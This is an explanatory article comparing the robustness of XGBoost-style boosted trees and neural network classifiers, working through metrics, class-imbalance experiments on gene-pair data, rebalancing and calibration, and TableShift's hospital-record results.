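# Robustness of deep learning and gradient-boosted tree classifiers in autonomous driving and medical diagnosis

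## How the two kinds of classifier work and what robustness means

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several categories. In a self-driving car, classifiers label what the cameras and other sensors detect as pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles or background. In a hospital, they separate patients who probably have a disease from those who probably do not. Most of these classifiers are either deep neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple arithmetic units, or gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. XGBoost is the best-known software for building boosted trees.

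Developers normally test a classifier on data that resemble its training data. The data it receives on roads and in hospitals differ, for example because of snow, a new scanner, an older population or a disease that has become rare. A classifier is robust to the degree that it keeps its accuracy through such changes. *Investigating the Robustness of Artificial Intelligent Algorithms with Mixture Experiments* (Lian, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) requires both high accuracy and low variability across scenarios. The accuracy condition is needed because a classifier that performs equally badly in every scenario also has low variability.

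### Scores and thresholds

A classifier usually computes a score for each category, often a probability, before choosing a category. Suppose a car's software gives a shape at the roadside a score of 0.30 for "pedestrian". The car's response depends on the threshold, the score above which the software treats the shape as a person. With the same model, the car drives on if the threshold is 0.50 and brakes if it is 0.20.

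Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use the example of ADNEX, a regression formula that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10%. Patients at or above it have advanced surgery, and those below it have a more conservative operation. A woman with an estimate of 12% therefore has the advanced operation even though her tumour is most likely benign.

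### Boosted trees

A decision tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests that lead to a leaf, which holds a number. One small tree predicts crudely, so boosting adds together the numbers from many trees. Chen and Guestrin (2016) set out the arithmetic in *XGBoost*, and it is simple enough to follow by hand.

In an invented ward of 40 patients, 20 deteriorated within a day. The model starts from a score of 0 for everyone, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The error is +0.5 for each patient who deteriorated and −0.5 for each who stayed stable. The first tree splits the patients by blood lactate, and of the 20 in the high-lactate leaf, 15 deteriorated. XGBoost calculates the leaf's value by dividing the sum of the errors in the leaf by the sum of p(1 − p) plus a penalty. Here p is each patient's current probability, and the penalty keeps the values small. With a penalty of 1, the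 value is (15 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.5) / (20 × 0.25 + 1), or about 0.83. These patients' score therefore rises from 0 to about 0.83, which the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns into a probability of 0.70.

A high-lactate patient who deteriorated now has an error of 0.30, and one who stayed stable has an error of −0.70. The software fits the second tree to these errors, and a split on heart rate might add 0.50 to the score for a fast pulse. A third tree might add 0.30 for rapid breathing. A patient with all three signs then has a score of 0.83 + 0.50 + 0.30 = 1.63, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84. Real models often contain hundreds of trees, and a shrinkage factor scales each new one down so that later trees can make further corrections.

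Hospital tables have many missing values because doctors don't order every test for every patient. XGBoost gives each split a default branch for missing values, choosing the branch that worked best on the training data. This is convenient, but it builds the training hospital's test-ordering habits into the model.

### Neural networks

A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Many units form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer gives one number per category, and a function called softmax converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one.

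A neural network starts training with random weights. The software repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it, a procedure called gradient descent. Boosting, by contrast, adds new trees without changing the earlier ones.

An image has too many pixels for each unit in a network to practically have a separate weight for every one. A convolutional neural network (CNN) instead slides the same small filter, such as a three-by-three grid of weights, across the whole image. One filter might respond to vertical edges wherever they occur. Later layers combine these responses to detect larger patterns, such as a wheel or the margin of a tumour.

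CNNs and other deep networks are well suited to camera images, scans and point clouds from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) covers networks that detect cars from combined camera and lidar data, and others that interpret medical images. Boosted trees are well suited to tables, where each column has a fixed meaning. The columns might hold a patient's vital signs and laboratory values, or a vehicle's speed, acceleration and brake pressure.

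The division is much firmer for images than for tables. *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues, 2023) compared 19 methods on 176 tabular datasets. On the 98 datasets where nearly all the methods ran to completion, the boosted-tree program CatBoost had the best average rank, but almost every method came first on at least one dataset and last on another. TabPFN, a network with extensive prior training, ranked close behind CatBoost and ahead of XGBoost, another boosted-tree program. Boosted trees had their clearest advantage on irregular data, with skewed columns or many extreme values. On about a third of the datasets, light tuning of one good model mattered more than the choice between networks and boosted trees.

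### Outside the training range

The two kinds of classifier behave very differently when an input lies beyond anything in the training data. If the highest lactate split in any tree is at 6 mmol/L, two otherwise identical patients with lactate levels of 7 and 20 land in the same leaves and get the same score. *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* (Wang, He and Hahn, 2022) describes this as a basic limit of tree methods, including XGBoost, whose predictions stay constant however far an input lies beyond the training data.

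The output of a network with ReLU units keeps changing as inputs move beyond the training range. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained such networks on curved functions and found that the predictions became straight lines almost immediately outside that range. They also proved that the output of a wide two-layer network, under idealised training, approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin.

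Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, illustrate the effect with the curve y = x² and training data between −3 and 3. Beyond 3, a ReLU network continues along its last slope, roughly 6x − 9. At x = 6 it returns about 27, but the true value is 36. A tree trained on the same data would stay near 9. The network is closer only because the curve keeps rising. If the curve levelled off at 9 instead, the tree would be right and the network would be badly wrong. The outputs of networks with GELU units, which are standard in many newer designs, usually also grow without limit, while those of networks with older sigmoid units flatten out.

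A telecommunications study shows how large errors can be outside the training range. In *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026), XGBoost was the strongest model for some targets but did very badly on two others, with R² values of −12.46 and −113.44. Always predicting the average would score zero. The test data included a day when one input reached 15.3, compared with a maximum of 7.5 in training. The paper recommends neural networks wherever extreme events may occur, but one extreme day is weak evidence for such a general rule. The x² example suggests that the better type of model depends on how the true relationship behaves outside the training range.

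A ReLU network can be highly confident about an input that is far from its training data. As an input moves outward in a straight line, the gap between the highest category score and the rest keeps widening, and softmax turns a wide gap into a probability near one. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this happens in almost every direction. The proof assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded.

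*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite in experiments with eight kinds of shift, mostly in images. Predictions often drifted towards a constant as inputs became less familiar, because unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, until the network's built-in constants dominated the output. Exceptions included deliberately manipulated inputs. In a classifier, the constant is close to the proportions of the categories in the training data. If pedestrians made up 2% of the training examples, a strange-looking pedestrian would get a score near 0.02 and fall below any likely threshold. Rocha and colleagues consider this drift in some respects more dangerous than a runaway output, because a plausible number arouses less suspicion.

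### Measures of performance

Four counts describe a classifier's results at a given threshold. Van Calster and colleagues used data on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. ADNEX scored 414 of the malignant tumours above the 10% threshold (true positives) and 20 below it (false negatives). It scored 164 of the 460 benign tumours above the threshold (false positives) and 296 below it (true negatives).

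Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the classifier detects, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of negatives that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here 414 of 578, or 72%. A doctor who sees an alert needs the PPV, because sensitivity and specificity apply to patients grouped by their true diagnosis, which the doctor does not yet know.

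All three change with the threshold, but the AUC does not. It is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it at 0.91, even though no woman would then reach the 10% threshold. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, which the AUC does not measure. ADNEX did less well on calibration, with 23% more cancers in the data than its probabilities implied.

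PPV also depends on prevalence, the share of people who have the disease. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) derives the relation from Bayes' theorem:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the rate of correct alerts, and the denominator is that rate plus the rate of false alerts. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, used on 10,000 people.

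| Prevalence | People with the disease | Correct alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |
| 2% | 200 | 180 | 980 | 16% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 18 | 998 | 2% |

The test is equally good in every row, but about two in three alerts are correct at a prevalence of 20%, compared with about one in 56 at 0.2%.

### Four meanings of robustness

The table is an example of label shift, in which the proportions of the classes change while each class looks the same as before. Medical researchers often call this prevalence shift. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on detecting early cancer in the oesophagus, lists the season and the way researchers select patients among the causes of such shifts. A pure label shift does not change sensitivity or specificity, but it does upset calibration. If a model is well calibrated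 and its threshold is 10%, at least 10% of its alerts must be correct, so a PPV of 2% would mean that its probabilities no longer fit the population. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that, across 30 medical image tasks, these shifts led to poor calibration, unsuitable thresholds and test scores that misrepresented performance in use. Lian and colleagues also varied label shift in their experiment with a CNN and XGBoost.

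A new population is a harder test because the classes themselves may look different, for example if patients are older or the scanner comes from another manufacturer. Sensitivity and specificity can then fall too, and there is no formula for predicting by how much. The National Academies report that models trained on particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines, and that systems for pneumonia and retinal disease do poorly on data from other hospitals. Researchers check for such losses through external validation, which tests the finished model on data from a place or period not used to build it.

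Corruption degrades the input without changing the patient or the road itself. Fog, glare or a dirty lens can corrupt a camera image, and an inexperienced operator can corrupt an ultrasound scan. Researchers usually measure robustness to corruption by averaging a classifier's performance over many corrupted inputs.

A classifier has worst-case robustness at an input x, for a distance ε, if it gives every input within ε of x the same category as x. A single counterexample refutes this, and an adversary may search for one. In a 2018 experiment that the National Academies describe, researchers put stickers on stop signs and a network classified them as speed limit signs. Random tests can easily miss such inputs, so only formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every input within ε of x, can establish worst-case robustness.

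A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence that a model will do well on the others. For example, recalibrating a model for a population where the disease is rarer does not help it classify images taken through a dirty lens.

### Averages and the cost of errors

Average accuracy gives every case the same weight, so errors in a rare scenario barely lower it. Suppose 99% of the test images for a car's classifier show ordinary daylight scenes and 1% show pedestrians on unlit roads. If the classifier is right on 99.9% of the daylight images and 60% of the night images, its overall accuracy is 99.5%, even though it fails to recognise 40% of the pedestrians at night.

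The same thing happens with real patients. The review *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification* lists an XGBoost model for type 2 diabetes with an accuracy of 84.97%, a specificity of 98.08% and a sensitivity of 11.62%. The model missed nearly nine in ten people with diabetes. The three figures imply that about 15% of the people in the test had diabetes, so a rule that flagged nobody would have been about 84.8% accurate. The model's AUC was 0.82, which suggests that its ranking of patients was usable and that a lower threshold would have caught many more cases.

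Accuracy also gives a missed case and a false alarm equal weight, though they are rarely equally bad. Using ADNEX's 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a real cancer. Clinicians from several countries disagreed about the right threshold, with answers ranging from 5%, which allows 19 unnecessary operations per cancer, to 40%, which allows three for every two cancers.

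Net benefit is a measure that includes this rate. It is the share of all patients who are true positives minus the share who are false positives, the latter multiplied by t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold. For ADNEX at 10%, this gives 414/894 − (164/894 × 1/9), or 0.44. Sending every woman for advanced surgery would give 0.43. The model's advantage is small because nearly half of these women had cancer and, at this threshold, a missed cancer counts as nine times worse than an unnecessary operation.

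In driving, the harm from a missed detection and a false alarm is just as unequal, and there is less time to correct an error. If the car misses a pedestrian, that person can die within seconds. A false alarm usually does less harm, but braking hard for a shadow on a fast road risks a rear-end collision, and passengers will stop using a car that does it often. In hospitals, false alarms take up nurses' and doctors' time and may lead them to ignore correct alerts too, which is a recurring worry with sepsis alarms.

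## A designed experiment on class imbalance: a neural network against XGBoost

Class imbalance, meaning unequal class proportions in the training data, leaves a classifier few examples of the rare classes to learn from. Most road images contain no cyclist, for example, and most patients on a ward do not have sepsis. The problem grows if the proportions change after training. TableShift, a benchmark of tabular datasets, found a strong link between such changes and losses of accuracy.

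Lian and colleagues, four statisticians at Virginia Tech, studied imbalance by training a CNN and XGBoost on different mixes of classes, chosen in advance, and comparing the results. Their study, "Robustness with respect to class imbalance in artificial intelligence classification algorithms", appeared in the *Journal of Quality Technology* in 2021. In *Artificial Intelligence and Statistics for Quality Technology*, their introduction to that issue, Colosimo, del Castillo and colleagues (2021) present the study as an example of how the design of industrial experiments can help machine learning.

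### Seven training mixes and three kinds of test

The plan comes from mixture experiments, which engineers use to study blends of ingredients. The shares in a blend add up to one, so raising one share means lowering another, and the same is true of class proportions. For three ingredients, the standard plan has seven blends: each ingredient alone, each pair in equal halves, and all three in equal thirds. A classifier cannot learn a class without examples, so Lian and colleagues set a minimum share of 1%. In their "pure" mixes, one class makes up 98% of the examples and the other two make up 1% each. In their paired mixes, two classes make up 49.5% each and the third makes up 1%.

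The experiment uses two datasets of gene pairs, KEGG with 92,472 pairs and Bone Marrow with 80,253. Each pair belongs to one of three classes, which the paper identifies only by number, and each dataset contains the three classes in equal numbers. For each pair, a grid records how often cells show each combination of activity levels in the two genes. Yuan and Bar-Joseph used both datasets in 2019 to infer relationships between genes from single-cell measurements.

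The CNN received the whole grid, as if it were a small image. XGBoost received only the row sums, the column sums and the sum of the diagonal.

Seven mixes, two algorithms and two datasets make 28 runs, and Lian and colleagues repeated each run three times. They did this for three kinds of test set:

- In the Balanced scenario, the test set contains equal thirds whatever the training mix.
- In the Consistent scenario, the test set has the same mix as the training set.
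- In the Reverse scenario, common classes become rare and rare ones common. A model trained on 98% class 1 meets a test set with 1% class 1 and 49.5% of each other class.

The experiment produced 252 observations, which *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes as part of a public data repository.

Each training set was 10% of the size of the full dataset, and each test set 25%. For Bone Marrow, a training set had about 8,025 examples, with about 80 from a 1% class. Lian and colleagues wanted a large test set for reliable results and a small training set to make learning harder. The class sizes also limited how large the sets could be. When one class makes up 98% of both sets, the design requires examples equal to 34.3% of the full data from a class that holds only 33.3%. This was possible only because they drew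 the training examples with replacement, so some occur more than once.

### Measuring accuracy and variability

Lian and colleagues calculated an AUC for each of the three classes and took the mean. They measured variability as the logarithm of the standard deviation of the three AUCs. If the AUCs are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.05, which has a natural logarithm of about −3.0. A lower value means that the classifier performs more evenly across the three classes.

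The standard deviation of AUC across classes is useful for detecting uneven performance. A car's classifier with an excellent AUC for vehicles and a poor one for cyclists has a respectable mean but a large standard deviation. However, the measure does not quite fit the definition of robustness that Lian and colleagues start from, which requires low variability across scenarios. A classifier could have an AUC of 0.95 for every class in one scenario and 0.60 for every class in another. Its standard deviation would be zero in both scenarios, despite the large drop in performance. Detecting that drop requires comparing the mean AUC between scenarios.

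### The regression and a worked example

Lian and colleagues fitted a regression to the results of each scenario. For the CNN on the Bone Marrow data, it has the form

mean AUC = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₁₂x₁x₂ + b₁₃x₁x₃ + b₂₃x₂x₃

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the training proportions of the three classes. Further terms adjust the prediction for XGBoost and for the KEGG data.

Most regressions have an intercept, a constant that applies whatever the inputs are. This one has none because the proportions always add up to one. A constant of 0.5 is the same as 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃, so the first three coefficients already include it. With a separate intercept, infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit the data equally well. Squared terms are redundant for the same reason, since x₁² equals x₁ − x₁x₂ − x₁x₃.

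Each of the first three coefficients is therefore a predicted AUC for a CNN trained on one class alone. In the Balanced scenario they are 0.4400, 0.5455 and 0.8599. The product terms, with coefficients of 0.5989, 0.6472 and 0.5512, add the benefit of mixing classes. When each class makes up a third of the training data, the prediction for the CNN is

(0.4400 + 0.5455 + 0.8599)/3 + (0.5989 + 0.6472 + 0.5512)/9 = 0.615 + 0.200 = 0.815

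For XGBoost, the regression adds 0.2532x₁ + 0.1660x₂ − 0.0148x₃. With equal thirds this comes to 0.135, which raises the prediction to 0.95.

If class 1 makes up 98% of the training data, the first term is 0.4400 × 0.98, or 0.431, and the others add 0.026, so the CNN's predicted AUC falls to 0.46. XGBoost's is about 0.25 higher, at 0.71. An AUC of 0.46 is slightly worse than chance, most likely because a smooth formula fits poorly at the extreme corner of the design and the CNN was close to guessing.

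The same calculation for all seven mixes gives the following predictions for Bone Marrow in the Balanced scenario.

| Training mix (class 1 / 2 / 3) | CNN | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 98 / 1 / 1 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| 1 / 98 / 1 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 1 / 1 / 98 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 1 / 49.5 / 49.5 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 49.5 / 1 / 49.5 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 49.5 / 49.5 / 1 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

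Every row uses the same kind of test set, so the differences come from the training mix. The gap between the best and worst rows is 0.41 for the CNN and 0.24 for XGBoost. On these data, XGBoost was more accurate and less sensitive to the training mix.

Lian and colleagues conclude that balanced training generally gives the highest accuracy. That is true of XGBoost in the table, but the CNN does better with 98% class 3 than with equal thirds. According to the regression, the CNN's best mix would be about 10% class 1, 16% class 2 and 74% class 3, with a predicted AUC of 0.89. Zheng and colleagues also note that both algorithms need a larger share of class 3 to reach their maximum on Bone Marrow, though XGBoost improves only from 0.95 to 0.96. Equal thirds is still a sensible default if nothing is known about the classes.

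### The size of XGBoost's advantage

XGBoost's mean AUC was higher than the neural network's by an average of 0.135 in the Balanced scenario, 0.143 in the Consistent scenario and 0.111 in the Reverse scenario (all p-values below 0.001). Strictly, these figures apply only to Bone Marrow, because they leave out the regression's separate term for XGBoost on KEGG. Adding that term reduces the advantage on KEGG to 0.093, 0.124 and 0.079, although the adjustment is statistically significant only in the Balanced scenario.

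The advantage also depends heavily on which class dominates. In the Balanced scenario on Bone Marrow, it is about 0.25 when class 1 makes up 98% of the training data, 0.17 when class 2 does, and absent when class 3 does. The average of 0.135 is therefore a poor guide to the advantage for any particular class mix.

The low p-values show that XGBoost's advantage would probably hold in another round of sampling from these gene pairs, but not that it would hold on other data. The 84 results in each scenario come from repeated samples of the same two datasets, which Yuan and Bar-Joseph prepared in the same way. A claim about classifiers in general would need many more datasets.

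Older comparisons produced a different ranking. Potolea and Lemnaru (2011) found that a multilayer perceptron handled imbalance best among the methods they tried. They cite earlier research that found C5.0, a decision-tree program, to be the most sensitive to it. These results do not contradict those of Lian and colleagues, because a single tree is much weaker than hundreds of boosted ones and a multilayer perceptron lacks the sliding filters of a CNN. But they make it hard to believe that trees in general resist imbalance better than neural networks do.

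### A low spread can mean a useless classifier

In the Reverse scenario, the standard deviation between classes was about four times as large for XGBoost as for the CNN, according to a table in the 2020 preprint by Lian and colleagues. The table gives an effect of 1.418 on the logarithm of the standard deviation, with a p-value of 0.003. This contradicts their statement that the choice of algorithm had no significant effect on the spread between classes in that scenario. In the other two scenarios the difference was not significant, with p-values of 0.263 and 0.359.

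In the Reverse result, the CNN's AUC varied less across the three classes than XGBoost's, but nearly all of this difference comes from mixes with a lot of class 1. With 98% class 1 on Bone Marrow, the regression predicts a standard deviation of about 0.0002 for the CNN and 0.025 for XGBoost, with mean AUCs of 0.49 and 0.67. The CNN's predicted AUC varies so little there because it is at about chance level for every class. A network that learned to give almost every input the same scores would produce this pattern.

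XGBoost's larger spread therefore does not count against it here. A hospital that compares classifiers across patient groups by spread alone could be misled in the same way, so it is safer to look at the AUC of the worst group.

### Why class 3 seemed so important

Lian and colleagues found that the share of class 3 mattered most for accuracy in all three scenarios. The better evidence for this is the gap between the coefficients, which are predicted AUCs. In the Balanced scenario, the coefficient is 0.86 for class 3 and 0.44 and 0.55 for the other two classes, with standard errors below 0.02. Lian and colleagues also point out that class 3 had the largest t-statistic, which is a coefficient divided by its standard error. That statistic tests whether a coefficient differs from zero, which means little here because even random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

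Lian and colleagues suggest that the examples in class 3 are more informative than the others. The way AUC works with three classes may also play a part. The AUC for class 1 compares class 1 with classes 2 and 3 together, so it depends on how common each of those two is in the test set. Suppose a classifier always ranks class 1 above class 3 but ranks classes 1 and 2 at random relative to each other. Its AUC for class 1 is 0.75 on a test set of equal thirds. If class 3 makes up 98% of the test set and the other two share the rest, the same classifier's AUC rises above 0.99, because nearly all the comparisons are with class 3. If class 3 makes up only 1%, the AUC drops to 0.51.

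The CNN's results on Bone Marrow follow this pattern. When 98% of the training data is class 3, its predicted mean AUC is 1.00 in the Consistent scenario, 0.86 in the Balanced scenario and 0.74 in the Reverse scenario. Some of that apparent loss of robustness may come from harder comparisons in the test set. This problem does not arise with two classes, because all the negatives come from one class.

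Lian and colleagues also ranked the classes with Shapley values, which measure how much each term of the regression moves its predictions. Here these values depend on the unit of measurement, although the paper states that they do not. Expressing the standard deviation in percentage points instead of fractions adds 4.6 to every logarithm, and therefore to each of the first three coefficients. In the Balanced scenario, the coefficient for class 1 changes from −4.63 to −0.03. Class 1 then drops from the most important class for the spread to the least important, although the classifiers have not changed.

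The preprint also contains a few slips. Its list of runs for the CNN on Bone Marrow repeats the mix with 98% class 3 and omits the one with 98% class 1, which is the mix in the worked example. The regression probably used the right mixes, because its standard errors are the same for all three classes, as they would be in a symmetrical design. But the Shapley values match the list with the repeated run. For accuracy in the Balanced scenario, the preprint gives 0.118 for class 1 and 0.250 for class 3, while the intended design would give 0.122 and 0.238. The error is too small to affect the ranking. One passage also swaps the codes for the two datasets, but the definitions elsewhere in the preprint agree with those of Zheng and colleagues.

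### Limits of the comparison

The preprint cites autonomous driving and medical diagnosis as reasons to care about robustness, but its own data are on gene pairs. The test sets differ from the training sets only in their class proportions, so the experiment covers label shift but no other kind of shift, such as those caused by changes in weather, scanners or patient age. The Virginia Tech group did use driving records in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021), which discusses how often self-driving test cars hand control back to a person.

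The two algorithms also received different inputs. For a grid of 32 rows and 32 columns, the CNN would have 1,024 numbers and XGBoost 65. The row and column sums describe how active each gene is by itself, and only the diagonal sum reflects how the two genes vary together. The smaller input could have handicapped XGBoost, but it could equally have helped, because with 8,000 training examples a short list of good summaries is easier to learn from than a large grid. Since the algorithm and the input always changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Giving the same summaries to a small network, or the flattened grid to XGBoost, would have helped to separate them.

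The row and column sums may also have helped XGBoost recognise individual genes, which could inflate its score. Each dataset has more than 80,000 pairs, but a mammal has only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so many genes must appear in several pairs. Lian and colleagues split the pairs at random, which puts the same gene in both the training and the test data. XGBoost could then identify a gene by its row sums and score well if that gene's pairs usually belong to one class, without learning anything about relationships between genes. The CNN could extract the same information from the grid, but it would first have to learn to add up the rows. The same problem arises in medical datasets when scans of one patient appear in both the training and the test data.

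The small training sets probably favoured XGBoost as well. Lian and colleagues trained a CNN designed by Yuan and Bar-Joseph on about a tenth of the available examples. Light tuning made a large difference in the tests by McElfresh and colleagues, so any comparison with a borrowed network should be treated with caution.

Finally, the total size of the training set never changed, so a class that became rarer in proportion also lost examples. *On the combined effect of class imbalance and concept complexity* (2021) lists scarcity of data, overlap between classes and the complexity of the concept to be learned among the main influences on classifiers under imbalance. In the Bone Marrow runs, a 1% class had about 80 examples, whereas a disease with the same share of a hospital database of a million patients would have 10,000. A classifier might learn the disease well from that many examples,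 despite the imbalance. An experiment would have to vary the size of the training set as well as its class proportions to separate the effects of scarcity and imbalance.

### Does rebalancing help?

Lian and colleagues recommend choosing a training set that is balanced across the classes. Their experiment supports this in one respect, because the ranking of cases held up when the class proportions changed severely. After balanced training on Bone Marrow, the predicted AUC in the Reverse scenario, where one class made up 98% of the test set, was 0.80 for the CNN and 0.91 for XGBoost.

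But the balanced training sets contained about 2,675 examples of each class, all drawn from a large supply. Moving from a 98/1/1 mix to equal thirds gave each rare class more than 30 times as many examples. A hospital with records of only 80 patients with a disease cannot do this. It can copy those records, give them extra weight, or discard records of healthy patients until the groups are equal in size. None of these adds information about the disease, and the last loses information about healthy patients. The experiment is therefore better evidence for collecting more cases of a rare class than for rebalancing existing cases.

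Rebalancing also distorts the predicted probabilities, by an amount that follows from Bayes' theorem. Suppose that 1% of patients have a disease and developers train a model on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. The population has 99 healthy patients for each sick one, but the training data has only one. A model that fits the training data well will therefore overstate the odds of disease (the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease) by a factor of 99.

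A patient whose true risk is 1% gets an estimate of 50%. For a true risk of 10%, the odds of 1 to 9 become 11 to 1, which gives an estimate of 92%. If doctors operate when the estimated risk reaches 10%, as with ADNEX, they will now operate on patients whose true risk is as low as just over 0.1%.

Lian and colleagues measured only AUCs, which do not measure calibration, so their results cannot show whether balanced training harmed it. It very probably did in their Reverse scenario, because a model trained on three classes in equal proportions and then tested on a 98/1/1 mix would overstate the odds of each rare class, relative to the common one, by a factor of about 98.

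Developers can undo the distortion if they know the true prevalence. In the example, they divide the predicted odds by 99, which for most classifiers means subtracting 4.6 from the score before converting it into a probability. The correction is exact only if the rebalanced data still contain a random selection from each class and the model fits them well. It is less reliable after SMOTE, a popular method that creates new examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones, because these examples change the distribution of features within the class. The safest check is to compare the corrected probabilities with outcomes in patients sampled at the natural prevalence.

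For developers who only want to catch more of the rare cases, it is often simpler to lower the decision threshold than to rebalance the data, and doing so keeps the probabilities intact. In the example, a threshold of 1% on a well-fitted model trained on the original data selects the same patients as a threshold of 50% on the rebalanced model. *Balancing the Scales* compared changing the threshold with SMOTE and with extra weight for the rare class, in 9,000 experiments using 15 classifiers on 30 datasets. All three generally did better than no adjustment. Changing the threshold was the most consistent, but results varied a good deal between datasets and it was not always the best choice.

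*An empirical evaluation of imbalanced data strategies* (2018) tried six strategies on 58 real datasets and found that the best one depended on the metric. This is to be expected if much of the benefit of rebalancing comes from, in effect, moving the decision threshold. That shift increases the number of cases detected at a fixed threshold, but it does not change the AUC and it makes calibration worse.

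Rebalancing may be worthwhile when a model fails to learn the rare class at all, as the CNN seems to have done when class 1 made up 98% of the data. Changing the threshold cannot fix a classifier that gives every input nearly the same score. The case for rebalancing is weak for a medical model that already ranks patients well, because doctors need accurate probabilities, and lowering the threshold will find more cases without distorting those probabilities.

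## Patient records and vehicle data under real shifts: boosted trees and networks compared

Lian and colleagues changed only the class proportions, but a new group of patients usually differs in age, illness and treatment as well. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared boosted trees and neural networks under such mixed changes, using 15 collections of real records.

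### How TableShift works

Each of the 15 tasks is a yes-or-no prediction from a table. Seven concern health, and the others cover subjects such as income, voting, home loans and schoolwork. For each task, one variable divides the records into a familiar group, used for training, and a shifted group, used only for testing. In the diabetes task, the models train on white non-Hispanic respondents to a US telephone survey and are tested on all other respondents. In the hypertension task, they train on people of normal weight or below and are tested on people who are overweight or obese.

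The shift gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on the shifted group and its accuracy on new records from the familiar group. Gardner and colleagues measured it for 19 methods:

- three boosted-tree programs, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost
- a plain multilayer network
- five networks designed for tables
- ten training methods designed for robustness, all of which produce neural networks

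Each method had 100 trials to find good settings for each task. The choice of settings used only data from the familiar group, because developers often have no data from the new one.

The accuracy of XGBoost or LightGBM, whichever did better on validation data, fell by between 1.25 percentage points, for income, and 34.49, for a task on pupils' answers at new schools. These figures probably overstate the effect of a typical change of population. Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a clear gap in accuracy, and where there was no obvious group to hold out, they chose the one that most reduced the boosted trees' accuracy. That choice also puts trees at a disadvantage against networks, so TableShift understates any lead that trees have.

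### The hospital tasks

Four tasks use hospital records. The first is to predict whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. The models train on patients with private or other insurance and are tested on those with Medicare or Medicaid, the US public programmes mainly for older and poorer people. The second is to predict whether an intensive-care stay will exceed three days, with Medicare patients as the shifted group. The third is to predict whether diabetic patients will be readmitted within 30 days, and the shifted group is patients who arrived through the emergency room. The fourth is to predict the onset of sepsis within six hours. Its training data come from patients' first 47 hours in intensive care and its shifted data from later hours.

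The published falls in accuracy are 6.30 points for deaths, 5.94 for readmission, 3.39 for length of stay and 6.05 for sepsis. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how well a trivial rule would have done, so the table compares four models with a rule that answers "no" for every patient. Each cell gives the accuracy on the familiar group and then on the shifted group, in per cent.

| Task | Always "no" | XGBoost | LightGBM | CatBoost | Plain network |
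|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 91.5 → 87.6 | 92.7 → 88.2 | 94.6 → 88.3 | 93.4 → 89.2 | 91.2 → 87.7 |
| Readmission | 58.4 → 50.6 | 65.1 → 60.5 | 65.8 → 59.8 | 65.9 → 61.8 | 64.8 → 61.2 |
| Length of stay | 60.2 → 54.4 | 71.0 → 66.9 | 68.9 → 65.5 | 71.0 → 67.4 | 59.9 → 54.4 |
| Sepsis | 98.8 → 92.5 | 98.8 → 92.5 | 98.8 → 92.8 | 98.8 → 92.5 | 98.8 → 92.5 |

For sepsis, nearly every model was exactly as accurate as the rule. Either the models raised almost no alerts, or their correct and false alerts cancelled out. Accuracy fell by about six points because the share of positive records rose from 1.2% to 7.5%, and it would have fallen about as much for a model that had learned nothing. The models may still have ranked patients usefully, but accuracy at a single threshold doesn't measure ranking.

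Most of the networks also matched the rule on deaths. Their accuracy fell by 3.9 points, compared with 6.3 for LightGBM, so a hospital choosing the model with the smallest drop would pick a network that identifies almost none of the patients who die. The CNN in the mixture experiment had a low spread for a similar reason. LightGBM's lead over the rule did shrink, from 3.1 points to 0.7, but the size of that loss is uncertain because the familiar test group had only 890 patients. CatBoost's lead barely changed, from 1.9 points to 1.6.

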